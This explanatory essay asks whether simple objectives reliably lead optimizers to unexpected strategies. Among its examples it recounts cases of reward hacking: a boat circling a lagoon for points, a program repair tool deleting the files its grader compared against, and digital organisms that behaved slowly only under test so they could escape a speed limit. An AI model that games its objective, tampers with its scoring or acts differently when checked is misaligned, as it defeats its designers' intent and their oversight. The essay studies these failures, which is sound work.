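# Do simple objectives reliably lead optimizers to unexpected strategies?

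## Objectives, optimizers and what counts as a surprise

In computing, an optimizer is a process that searches many candidates for ones that score high on some measure, called its objective. An evolutionary algorithm that breeds robot controllers for speed is an optimizer, and so is the training procedure that adjusts a game-playing program until it wins more points. The objective often fits on one line, but the candidates that score well on it can be intricate and unlike anything the designers had in mind. Researchers in artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in computers and machines), evolutionary computation and machine learning have long traded stories of such results. The best-known collections, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), contain dozens of them.

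The stories show that simple objectives can lead optimizers to unexpected strategies. Whether they do so reliably is a harder question, and nobody can answer it without first defining "strategy", "unexpected" and "reliably".

### A robot and its score

In an invented example, a designer wants a four-legged robot to walk in a simulated room. The robot's controller is a list of 20 numbers that set how its leg motors turn, and each number can take ten values. The simulator runs for ten seconds and returns the distance in metres between the robot's starting point and its body's final position. That distance is the objective, but it is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for walking.

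The search space is the set of all candidates the optimizer could produce, here 10^20 controllers. A computer testing a million per second would need about three million years to test them all, so any practical search tests only a tiny fraction of them.

A strategy is the way a candidate gets its score. Thousands of controllers with slightly different numbers may all produce the same strategy, such as a trot. Others may produce hops, a crawl on the front legs, or a lunge followed by a long slide on the belly. The objective ranks them all only by distance in metres.

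### Two search loops

Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* breaks an evolutionary algorithm into a few design choices: a data structure that can represent a solution, a measure of quality, and rules for selection and variation.

1. Fill a population with 100 random controllers.
2. Run each one in the simulator and record its distance. In an evolutionary algorithm the objective goes by the name of fitness function.
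3. Choose parents, with a bias towards the controllers that went furthest.
4. Make offspring, either by copying one parent and changing a few numbers at random (mutation) or by combining numbers from two parents (recombination).
5. Let the offspring replace some or all of the old population, and go back to step 2 until the allotted generations run out.

Selection depends only on the fitness number. No step refers to legs or gaits, and Eiben and Smith credit this absence of human preconceptions for the effective but unintuitive solutions that such algorithms often produce. They also say plainly that the loop guarantees little. An algorithm can be formally suited to a problem and still search it badly, and even when a run ends well, its designers may not know whether a better solution exists.

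Reinforcement learning usually adjusts one controller by trial and error, whereas evolution breeds many. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the standard account, in which an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action according to its policy (the rule that links states to actions), and receives a reward and a new state. For example, the robot's policy might take in the joint angles and set the motors twenty times a second, with the simulator returning the metres gained since the last step as the reward. These rewards add up to the final distance, so they express the same objective as the fitness function above. After a batch of trials, the learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high totals more frequent and the rest rarer.

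"Reward" here means a number that makes behaviour more or less frequent. The word can mislead, because the robot need not want the number or even have a sensor for it.

### How an objective reaches a language model

A language model, a network that produces text piece by piece, fits the same scheme, with the prompt as the state and the model as the policy. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the version with automatic checks. The model generates several candidate answers to a sampled question, and a verifier, a program that checks answers, returns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training then updates the model's parameters to make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

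*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that the reward can also come from human judgements or from running code the model wrote. In its formula, training increases the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, so the search favours answers that the reference model might plausibly have given. A heavy penalty narrows the range of strategies that training is likely to reach, whatever the reward.

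An objective can also reach the same model as words in a task. For example, someone tells an agent built on a language model to make a program faster and adds that the score is the running time on a test file. The model's parameters stay fixed during the task, and the search happens within the attempt, as the agent edits the program, times it, reads the result and edits again. Because the score is in the instructions, the agent can reason about how somebody will compute it, whereas a training reward may never appear in anything the model reads. Often both kinds of objective are at work, because developers train a model on passing tests and users then give it tasks that mention passing tests. If the agent does something odd, it can be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

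### The objective and any goal the system acquires

A system trained on an objective does not necessarily pursue that objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what, if anything, the system itself optimizes for. The paper uses "optimizer" more narrowly than it is used here, only for systems that search internally against an objective represented inside them. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but it does not search for anything itself.

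Hubinger and colleagues' main illustration is a maze. During training, an agent scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" give identical scores. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may head for the doors or, just as competently, for the red objects. The outer objective (Hubinger and colleagues say "base objective") is the measure the designers set, and an acquired goal is whatever the trained system itself pursues. The maze is a thought experiment. It shows that designers cannot distinguish the two goals from training scores, but not how often real systems acquire the wrong one.

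For the question of simple objectives, an unexpected strategy is a surprising way to score high on the outer objective, the measure the designers set. A robot that scores well by sliding on its belly has found such a strategy, though the slide isn't evidence of whether the robot has a goal. An agent that runs to red furniture would also surprise its designers, but its behavior doesn't count because it earns nothing on the outer objective.

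### Novelty and surprise

Psychologists who study creativity usually define a creative product as one that is both original and effective, and Lehman and colleagues adopt this definition for digital evolution. By this definition, a robot gait that nobody has seen before isn't creative if it goes nowhere, and neither is an ordinary trot, which works but isn't original. A novel strategy likewise has to be new and score well. The score determines how effective the strategy is on the objective, but whether it is new depends on who is judging. Benedek (2026) stresses in the encyclopedia entry *Creativity* that judgements of both originality and effectiveness vary with the time, the culture and the evaluator.

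A strategy that scores well on the objective can still be unwanted. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The belly slide is specification gaming if the designer wanted walking, but a clever solution if the designer only wanted a parcel moved across the room. Krakovna and colleagues place wanted and unwanted novel solutions on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to divide it.

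Lehman and colleagues define a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or theory. Surprise therefore depends on the observer, and a claim of surprise is incomplete unless it identifies that observer. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) adds the useful restriction that the observer must know the design in full.

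Ronald and Sipper also grade surprise. A mail cart that follows a painted line causes none, while at the other extreme an observer is completely taken aback. Between the two is what they call "unsurprising surprise", which they illustrate with an imagined engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors. Tests show that the robot picks up 72% of what it finds. The engineer had hoped for a working robot and got one, but cannot explain how its sensors and motors produce that result. The surprise is "unsurprising" because it stays within bounds that the engineer had accepted beforehand. This middle grade shows why "reliably unexpected" is not a contradiction, since a person can correctly predict on every run that something odd will turn up without ever predicting what it will be.

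Most claims of surprise come from people who already know the result. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once it has happened, and they ask readers to trust the experimenters' own reports. Those reports are reasonable evidence that the experimenters felt surprised, but weaker evidence of what they would have predicted. A list of expected strategies written before the run is much better evidence of that.

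### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People call a strategy unpredictable when the designer did not foresee it, when repeated runs give different strategies, or when only running the search would reveal it. These are separate claims. For example, every run might end in the same belly slide that the designer never thought of, or the runs might split between trotting and hopping when the designer had foreseen both.

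**Unforeseen by the designer.** This is surprise in the sense above, which depends on who is predicting and when. It is natural to measure reliability across tasks, because a designer who has watched one robot slide will expect the next one to slide too. One would take many tasks, have an informed observer list the expected strategies for each before running the searches, and report the share of tasks in which a high-scoring strategy was not on the list.

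An outcome can also count as a surprise because it **differs from run to run**, whatever any observer expected. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) gives a clear example using Avida, a software world in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete for the energy to run. Programs earned extra energy for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of bits and marks where they agree. Fifty populations started from the same ancestor under conditions that were identical except for the random numbers, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. It took between 51 and 721 mutational steps along the line of descent, and the first programs to perform it relied on between 17 and 43 instructions. Lenski and colleagues expected EQU to be much rarer when it was the only function that earned extra energy, and under that condition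 none of 50 populations evolved it.

So the result appeared in 46% of runs, by a different route each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also distinguish results from routes for language-model agents. Their outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Lenski's populations would score below 0.01 when all nine functions were rewarded and exactly 1 when only EQU was, because every run then failed. A separate measure, trajectory consistency, compares which actions the agent took in each run and in what order.

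How much runs differ also depends on how finely they are described. In *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, runs with different random seeds never produced exactly the same organism twice, yet every high-fitness organism regulated its genes through negative feedback. Similarly, runs of the toy robot would probably never produce the same 20 numbers twice, but they might all match if described only as "trots" or "slides".

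*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a large-scale property of a system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's small-scale rules and outside conditions, but only by simulating the system. One example is from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Bedau knew of no way to learn whether a certain five-cell pattern grows forever except to run the game. Because the definition depends on what derivations exist, even a faster or cleverer observer would have to simulate the system.

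Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, accepts that some processes may have no shortcut but disputes how much this limits prediction. Doubling the total, for example, is a shortcut for counting a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation. It takes only n steps over n generations, while adding each new cell singly takes 2^n − 1 additions. Where no such shortcut exists, Tabatabaei Ghomi argues, prediction fails only by the strictest standards, such as perfect precision or a single method that covers every case. Ordinary prediction comes in degrees, so even if nobody can derive the robot's final 20 numbers without running the search, somebody who notices how slippery the simulated floor is may well predict a slide.

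"Reliably" here would mean the share of tasks in which people failed to predict the strategy, at a stated level of detail, with every method they tried that took less work than running the full search. That share can fall later if someone finds a better method. Short pilot runs are hard to classify because they are themselves part of the search.

### Shares of runs and shares of tasks

The share of surprising results can depend heavily on whether one counts runs or tasks. Suppose there are 50 tasks with 100 runs each, and in every task exactly one run ends in an unforeseen strategy. Surprises then occur in 1% of runs but 100% of tasks, and a designer who ran each task only once would more likely than not see none. The share also depends on whether failed runs are counted. The 27 Avida populations that did not evolve EQU could not perform it in a surprising way, and excluding them raises the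 reported share.

There is no natural threshold for "reliably", so it is more useful to report how often simple objectives lead to unexpected strategies. Given a short objective and an optimizer, how often does the search end in a high-scoring strategy that an informed observer had not listed beforehand, measured as a share of tasks and as a share of runs within a task? How often do repeated runs agree on that strategy, and how often could a method using fewer resources than the search have revealed it?

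## Why a short objective leaves the strategy open

The toy robot is scored only on the metres it covers, so a trot, a string of hops and a belly slide that each cover 12 metres get the same score. The objective divides the search space into groups of strategies with equal scores, and a group can be any size. An optimizer only has to find one strategy in a high-scoring group, so something other than the objective determines which strategy a run ends with.

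A short objective can give the same top score to a very large number of outcomes. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together into flat shapes. They gave top fitness to any shape made of exactly 16 tiles, and there are 13,079,255 such shapes.

### Short objectives and rich environments

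A short objective leaves little open when the search space is small. Suppose the toy robot had only one adjustable number, with ten possible values. Its designer could watch all ten ten-second trials in under two minutes and know the best way to cover distance before any search began. With 20 such numbers, the objective is just as short, but there are 10^20 possible controllers, too many to watch.

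A longer objective can still leave many strategies open. If the designer adds a penalty for touching the floor with the belly, and the penalty rules out 99% of the 10^20 possible controllers, 10^18 remain. The objective "match this list of 20 numbers" would leave exactly one, but only a designer who already knew which controller they wanted could write it.

The Avida experiments suggest the opposite. Lenski and colleagues evolved the hardest logic function only with the longer objective. That objective also rewarded eight simpler functions, which gave the search intermediate steps to build on.

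Whether an optimizer finds an unexpected strategy depends mostly on the environment and the search space, because they determine how many ways of scoring well exist. Brevity matters mainly because a short objective rules out few of them.

### Common strategies come first

Suppose strategy A scores 10 and appears in 1 of every 1,000,000 random candidates, while strategy B scores 8 and appears in 1 of every 100. A sample of 10,000 candidates contains, on average, 100 examples of B and 0.01 of A. A random search needs 69 candidates for an even chance of finding B, and about 693,000 for an even chance of finding A.

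Selection can't favour A until an example of it appears. By then B has probably filled the population, and most new candidates are variations on B. The search may still reach A if a few small changes lead there from B and the score rises along the way. If every path to A lowers the score first, the search may stay with B for good.

Designers usually get their expectations from sources such as textbooks or animals, so there is no particular reason for those expectations to match how common each solution is in the search space. The space can contain very few instances of a familiar solution and many of one that nobody has thought about.

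In a well-known experiment with real robots, Watson et al. (2002) put eight small two-wheeled robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each controller had one input, indicating which of the robot's two light sensors was receiving more light. Four whole-number weights between −8 and 7 turned this input into speeds for the two motors, so there were 16^4, or 65,536, possible controllers. A robot gained "energy" whenever it reached the lamp. Robots with more energy broadcast their weights to their neighbours more often and accepted incoming weights less often, so successful controllers spread through the pen without a central computer.

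For comparison, the team hand-tuned a controller based on a classic design by Valentino Braitenberg, in which the robot keeps making small course corrections, alternating left and right. In many of the evolved populations, the robots instead turned constantly in one direction and changed the radius of the curve according to the light, looping their way to the lamp. Other robots corrected their heading by reversing along a small arc, and some drove to the lamp entirely backwards. The evolved robots eventually reached the lamp more often than the hand-tuned ones, although with six runs of each, the evidence for a real difference was only moderate.

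Looping may have won because spinning controllers are so common. Lehman and colleagues report that they fill an extremely large part of the search space, while Braitenberg's solution needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part. The wiring makes this plausible. If the wheels follow the weights exactly, about 70% of all 65,536 settings turn the robot the same way whichever sensor is brighter, and only about 20% turn it in opposite directions depending on which sensor is brighter. The 70% includes many robots that never reach the lamp, so this count doesn't show how common successful spinning is.

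Watson et al. were more cautious in their original paper. They listed looping's larger share of the search space as one of several possible explanations they had not tested. Looping might also survive mutation better, and it seemed to perform better. The robots read their light sensors infrequently, so a fast robot using the hand-tuned controller overshot before it could correct its course, whereas looping worked at higher speeds. Looping may therefore have been the best strategy as well as the most common one in the search space, and the results don't show which of these explains why it evolved. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment in which the most common strategy scores no better than its rivals.

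### When the common outcome is not the best

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, simulated populations of RNA in which a more common structure scores worse than a rarer one. RNA is a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit, and the chain folds into a structure. Many different chains fold into the same structure, and some structures are more common because vastly more chains fold into them. For chains of 20 units, *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports a gap of ten orders of magnitude between the most and least common structures.

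In Schaper and Louis's basic calculation, a population produces m mutants per generation, and a share φ of them has a certain structure. The chance that the structure does not appear in T generations is about e^(−mφT), so the median waiting time is ln 2/(mφ). If a structure is a thousand times rarer among the mutants, the wait is a thousand times longer. Fitness does not appear in the formula, because selection cannot act on a structure before it exists.

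In one test, a population started with one structure while two others, one common and one rare, were fitter. The common structure was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. Schaper and Louis named this effect the "arrival of the frequent".

The share φ is measured among mutants of the current population, not across the whole search space. In the RNA simulations the two shares were roughly proportional, but some structures that were common in the whole space could not be reached by any single mutation from the starting structure. For the toy robot, a strategy's share of all 10^20 controllers is a good guide to how often it appears in the first generation, but a rougher guide later, when most candidates descend from controllers that worked early.

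The other test uses the 16-tile shapes, which all had the same fitness. Only 17 of the possible shapes, about one in a million, look the same after a quarter turn, yet these made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Johnston and colleagues also drew 100 million genomes at random, without selection, and counted the shapes they produced. The counts closely predicted which 16-tile shapes took over in the evolutionary runs. This is much stronger evidence than the robot results, because differences in score cannot explain it.

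Natural RNA shows a similar pattern. For chains of 30 units, Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 of roughly three million possible structures in a database of natural molecules. Random sampling predicted fairly well how often each appeared (a correlation of 0.71). They expect the effect to be weaker for complex traits that depend on many genes, where variation may be more even in all directions. Search problems presumably differ in the same way, so the size of the bias has to be measured for each one.

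### Why common outcomes are often simple

The winning tile shapes were both common and symmetrical, and there is a general reason to expect symmetry. If monkeys type at random on keyboards with M keys, the chance that they type a particular sequence of 1,000 digits is 1/M^1000. But if a computer runs whatever they type as a program, a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times also produces 1,000 digits, and the chance of typing it is 1/M^21. Random programs are therefore far more likely to produce outputs that have short descriptions.

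A genome works somewhat like such a program. A symmetrical shape repeats its parts, so it takes fewer instructions to specify. The rest of the genome can vary without changing the shape, so more genomes produce it.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this intuition into a formula for the probability P(x) that a random input produces the output x:

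P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

Here K̃(x) estimates the length in bits of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the system but not on x. For RNA chains of 55 units they estimated a at 0.32, so every ten extra bits of complexity divide the upper bound on the probability by about nine.

They expect the formula to hold under five conditions:

- The rules that turn inputs into outputs are themselves simple.
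- There are many more inputs than outputs.
- There are many outputs.
- The rules are nonlinear.
- The system does not mostly produce outputs that look random but have a short hidden recipe, like the digits of π.

The formula worked well for RNA folding, equations for a biological clock, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants. As predicted, it failed when the rule was a large table of random numbers. Some of the table's outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler, because the rule itself was complicated. A simulator full of special cases might behave more like the random table, and it would then be hard to use simplicity to predict which strategies are common.

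The formula also sets only an upper limit on an output's probability, which prevents complex outputs from being common but allows simple ones to be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs have a limited total probability.

The same reasoning may apply to neural networks, which reinforcement learning often trains by adjusting many numbers called parameters. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that the mapping from a network's parameters to its behaviour meets the conditions above. Johnston and colleagues also point to evidence that standard training finds particular functions about as often as randomly sampling parameters does. If this holds widely,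 training neural networks favours common outcomes, as evolution does.

"Simple" here means short to describe, so a simple strategy can still be unfamiliar. Always turning in one direction is arguably a simpler way to steer than making a balanced series of corrections, but it struck people as odd.

### Pressures nobody wrote into the objective

Score and availability affect which strategy an optimizer selects, but some optimizers are also biased toward certain strategies as a side effect of how they generate new candidates.

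Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, gave an early example. Over the generations the programs kept growing, which researchers call bloat, until running them made the whole search very slow. Lehman and colleagues recount that much of the added code could be deleted without changing what the programs did.

Useless instructions spread through evolving programs because they make mutations less likely to damage working code. Suppose a program has 10 instructions, all necessary, and each offspring receives one random mutation. Every mutation hits working code and usually does harm. If the program also carries 90 useless instructions, only one mutation in ten hits working code. The longer program scores no higher, but more of its offspring still work, so its descendants take over.

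The same effect can let a lower-scoring strategy win. Strategies A and B have scores of 10 and 8. If candidates leave copies in proportion to their scores, A leaves 10 copies for every 8 that B leaves. If mutation then ruins half of A's copies but only a tenth of B's, 5 of A's still work, compared with 7.2 of B's. B spreads even though the search has already found A. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Schaper and Louis saw it at high mutation rates. Separately, they found that the rare structure often never appeared.

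In a starker case, researchers let digital populations evolve their own mutation rate, believing this would improve the results, but the rate evolved to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less does better over the next few generations. Without mutation, though, it has no source of new variants and eventually stops improving. According to Lehman and colleagues, the problem goes away when selection is not focused on short-term gains.

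Bloat and a mutation rate of zero affect which high-scoring candidates survive, but they aren't strategies for scoring high in the sense used here, because they don't raise a candidate's own score. They come from the optimizer, not the objective. Purely random sampling on the same objective would produce no bloat, because its candidates inherit nothing. Predicting where a search will end therefore requires knowing how it makes new candidates as well as what it rewards.

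### Does undecidability make surprise unavoidable?

A broader argument is that some surprise is unavoidable in principle. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in computer science that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them.

The classic version is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

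In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) extended this result to evolution. They treat an evolving system as a fixed rule that computes each state from the one before, and count the system as adapted when a short program could reconstruct its environment from the system's current state. For any program, it is possible to build a system that runs the program one step at a time, stays unadapted while the program runs, and becomes adapted once it stops. Anyone who could always predict when such systems adapt could therefore also solve the halting problem.

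Their main theorem concerns open-ended evolution, in which a process keeps producing new and more complex things. In their strong form of it, complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls back very far. They measure complexity in three ways, all of which count random strings as simple. If a system meets this definition while repeatedly adapting to a changing environment, no algorithm can list the times at which it is adapted, even with a complete description of the rule, the environment and the starting state. Any algorithm can get only a limited number of those times right, and none can compute the adapted behaviours in advance.

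This limit is real but applies to very few of the searches discussed here. The theorem assumes infinitely many possible states and infinite time. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give only one example of strong open-ended evolution, and no computer could run it because each step requires solving the halting problem. The toy robot's search has 100 controllers, ten-second trials and a fixed number of generations, so it always stops and its result can be computed, if necessary by running the search.

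The remaining question, as with Bedau's Game of Life pattern, is whether such a search has a shortcut. Some searches may well be computationally irreducible, meaning they have no shortcut, but undecidability in the general case does not show that any particular search is irreducible. Many programs are easy to predict, even though no method works for all of them.

Even if a search were irreducible, the less exact kinds of prediction that Tabatabaei Ghomi defends would still be possible, and statistical forecasts can work well. The exact length of the shortest description of an output is uncomputable, but Dingle and colleagues estimated it with a standard compression method. Their estimates were good enough to set accurate limits on the probabilities of RNA structures, of which there are around 10^13 at the length they studied. Likewise, the random sampling of tile shapes could predict how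 often each shape would win, but not which would win a given run.

Forecasts of this kind work best for common strategies. A trial sample of 10,000 random candidates would almost certainly include strategy B, but it would have only a 1% chance of including strategy A, which scores higher. If the real search then ran long enough to find A, the designer would still be surprised.

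## Loopholes in the score and faults in the simulator

The first strategy a search reaches may be what Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming, which requires a loophole in the objective or the environment. Some loopholes exist because the designer took a requirement for granted and left it out of the score. Others come from errors in the simulator's calculations, and the search then selects for whatever triggers those errors.

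A rough way to tell a loophole in the score from a fault in the simulator is to imagine building the winning candidate. A toy robot that slides on its belly would also slide across a real floor if the floor were slippery enough, so the problem is that the score counts only distance. If a robot shoots forward because its foot has sunk into the simulated floor, the simulator is at fault, because a real robot would go nowhere.

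### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Lehman and colleagues gathered the classic cases from the experimenters involved. One of the oldest comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, whose bodies and control networks could both mutate. In the experiments on land, a creature's fitness was its average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and stiff and fell over, and some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

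A 20-metre tower whose base stays in place moves its centre of mass about 10 metres sideways by toppling, so it averages 1 metre per second over a 10-second trial. It needs no working joints, and mutation can raise its score just by making it taller. Walking requires several joints to move in the right order before a creature covers much ground. Sims removed the tower's advantage by first simulating every creature without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tower began its trial lying down.

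Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. Fitness was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall, motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that began closest to the ground.

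Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better at jumping than before. Krcah watched them and saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. This earned an excellent score because the foot was the block that had started lowest.

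GenProg, a tool that evolves patches for faulty computer programs, produced several such cases. Its fitness function is the number of tests that a patched program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a buggy sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the same numbers as in the input. The researchers expected a repaired sorting routine, but GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order.

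In another GenProg experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were still plainly broken suddenly got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare the output with, so the rest of the population got perfect scores too. Krakovna and colleagues use "reward tampering" for cases where a system interferes with whatever represents or computes its objective. Designers often assume that candidates can't do this.

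The experimenters dealt with these exploits by changing the fitness function or banning certain actions, and GenProg eventually produced real repairs. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that GenProg matters mainly as an existence proof that software can generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

Charles Ofria was using digital organisms to study how populations cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop the organisms from getting faster at copying themselves. He paused the system whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise, although this procedure should have prevented any improvement.

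The test environment always supplied the same inputs, whereas inputs in the main environment varied. Selection had favoured mutants that stopped copying when they received the test inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly elsewhere. Ofria changed the test to draw its inputs at random, as the main environment did, but copying speeds still rose. The new organisms performed speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test, and if it passed, it went on to copy faster than its parent. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking actual copying speeds along each line of descent, and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

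### A boat race and Goodhart's law

The best-known early example from reinforcement learning appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers rewarded the agent with the game's score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race, but the agent's boat never finished.

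The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players. OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and from human ratings of the agent's play, but did not report a fix for this agent.

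Krakovna and colleagues classify the boat's behavior as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to the real goal. One form, potential-based shaping, is safe. In its simplest version, the agent gains points for progress along the course and loses the same number for going back, so any loop earns nothing overall. The targets in CoastRunners, however, gave points again on every lap.

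Such cases are often used to illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people or machines optimize it directly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) notes that the idea is usually attributed to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy, and gives the example of universities that reject their best applicants to look selective.

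This happens partly because a proxy can be accurate for the candidates people have already seen and wrong for others. Among people trying to win a boat race, those who hit more targets have probably also gone further round the course, but this needn't hold for a boat that isn't trying to win. Such a proxy can look reliable early in training. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

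### Errors that a search amplifies

A simulator can be very accurate on average and still mislead a search. Suppose it measures distance perfectly for all but one in a million controllers, and credits that one with an extra 1,000 metres. The average error is one millimetre, and a designer who checks a few hundred controllers will almost certainly find nothing wrong. A search that tries several million will probably hit a faulty one, and selection will keep it because it has by far the highest score.

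Sims ran into a simulator fault when he evolved swimming creatures and scored them by their speed through water. Instead of paddling or wriggling as he expected, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds. The simulator used Euler's method, which moves time forward in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The resulting errors were harmless in slow movements but built up in fast ones, which gave the twitching creatures free energy.

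The error grows sharply with the speed of the motion, as an idealized spring illustrates. Euler's method multiplies the spring's energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With 1,000 steps per second, a spring that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. If it swings ten times a second, its energy grows about fifty-fold each second. A simulator can therefore seem accurate for ordinary swimming but be badly wrong for a rapid twitch. Sims patched the exploit, and the finished system used a more accurate method that adjusted the length of its steps to the estimated error.

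Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different fault. If two parts of a creature's body touched at the corners in a certain way, the collision code threw the whole creature into the air. Sims fixed this too, and later creatures moved in ways that obeyed the simulated physics.

In Nick Cheney's work on soft robots, the candidates could influence how accurate the simulation was. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. It then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its steps.

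Robert Feldt's 1997 case involved software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the braking pressure on them. Feldt rewarded controllers that stopped the plane with little mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. He expected the search to need many generations, but almost perfect scores appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers.

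Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved controllers were producing forces too large for the computer to store. A number that exceeds its storage limit can roll over, as a car's mileage counter does, and the simulator sometimes calculated these forces as zero. In those cases it recorded no stress for landings that would have destroyed the aircraft. Lehman and colleagues do not say how Feldt repaired the calculation.

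In the video game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained networks to play it with a simple evolutionary method, using the game's score as fitness. In each generation they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each one play, and combined the best 50 into the next network. Players normally score by clearing one pyramid after another.

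One of the evolved players cleared the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The cubes began to blink, and the score rose rapidly until the time limit ended the game at close to a million points. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score for a program was around 24,000. The exploit was unreliable, however. Only one of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' three training runs with these settings reached such scores, and even that network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in their opening conditions.

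Another player repeatedly baited an enemy into jumping off the pyramid after it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points for the kill to win the life back, but Lehman and colleagues say that a known bug kept the game from counting the lost life. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues are right, the simulator worked correctly and the loophole was in the scoring rules.

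Neither account mentions a fix for either exploit, and it isn't clear that either needed one. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms mostly want to know how well an algorithm can raise a score, and for that purpose an exploit counts as a success.

### Does a longer objective cure the problem?

A natural response to a loophole is to add whatever the objective was missing. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down. To describe stacking properly, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Even this simple task takes a lot of detail to specify, and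 it is easy to leave something out.

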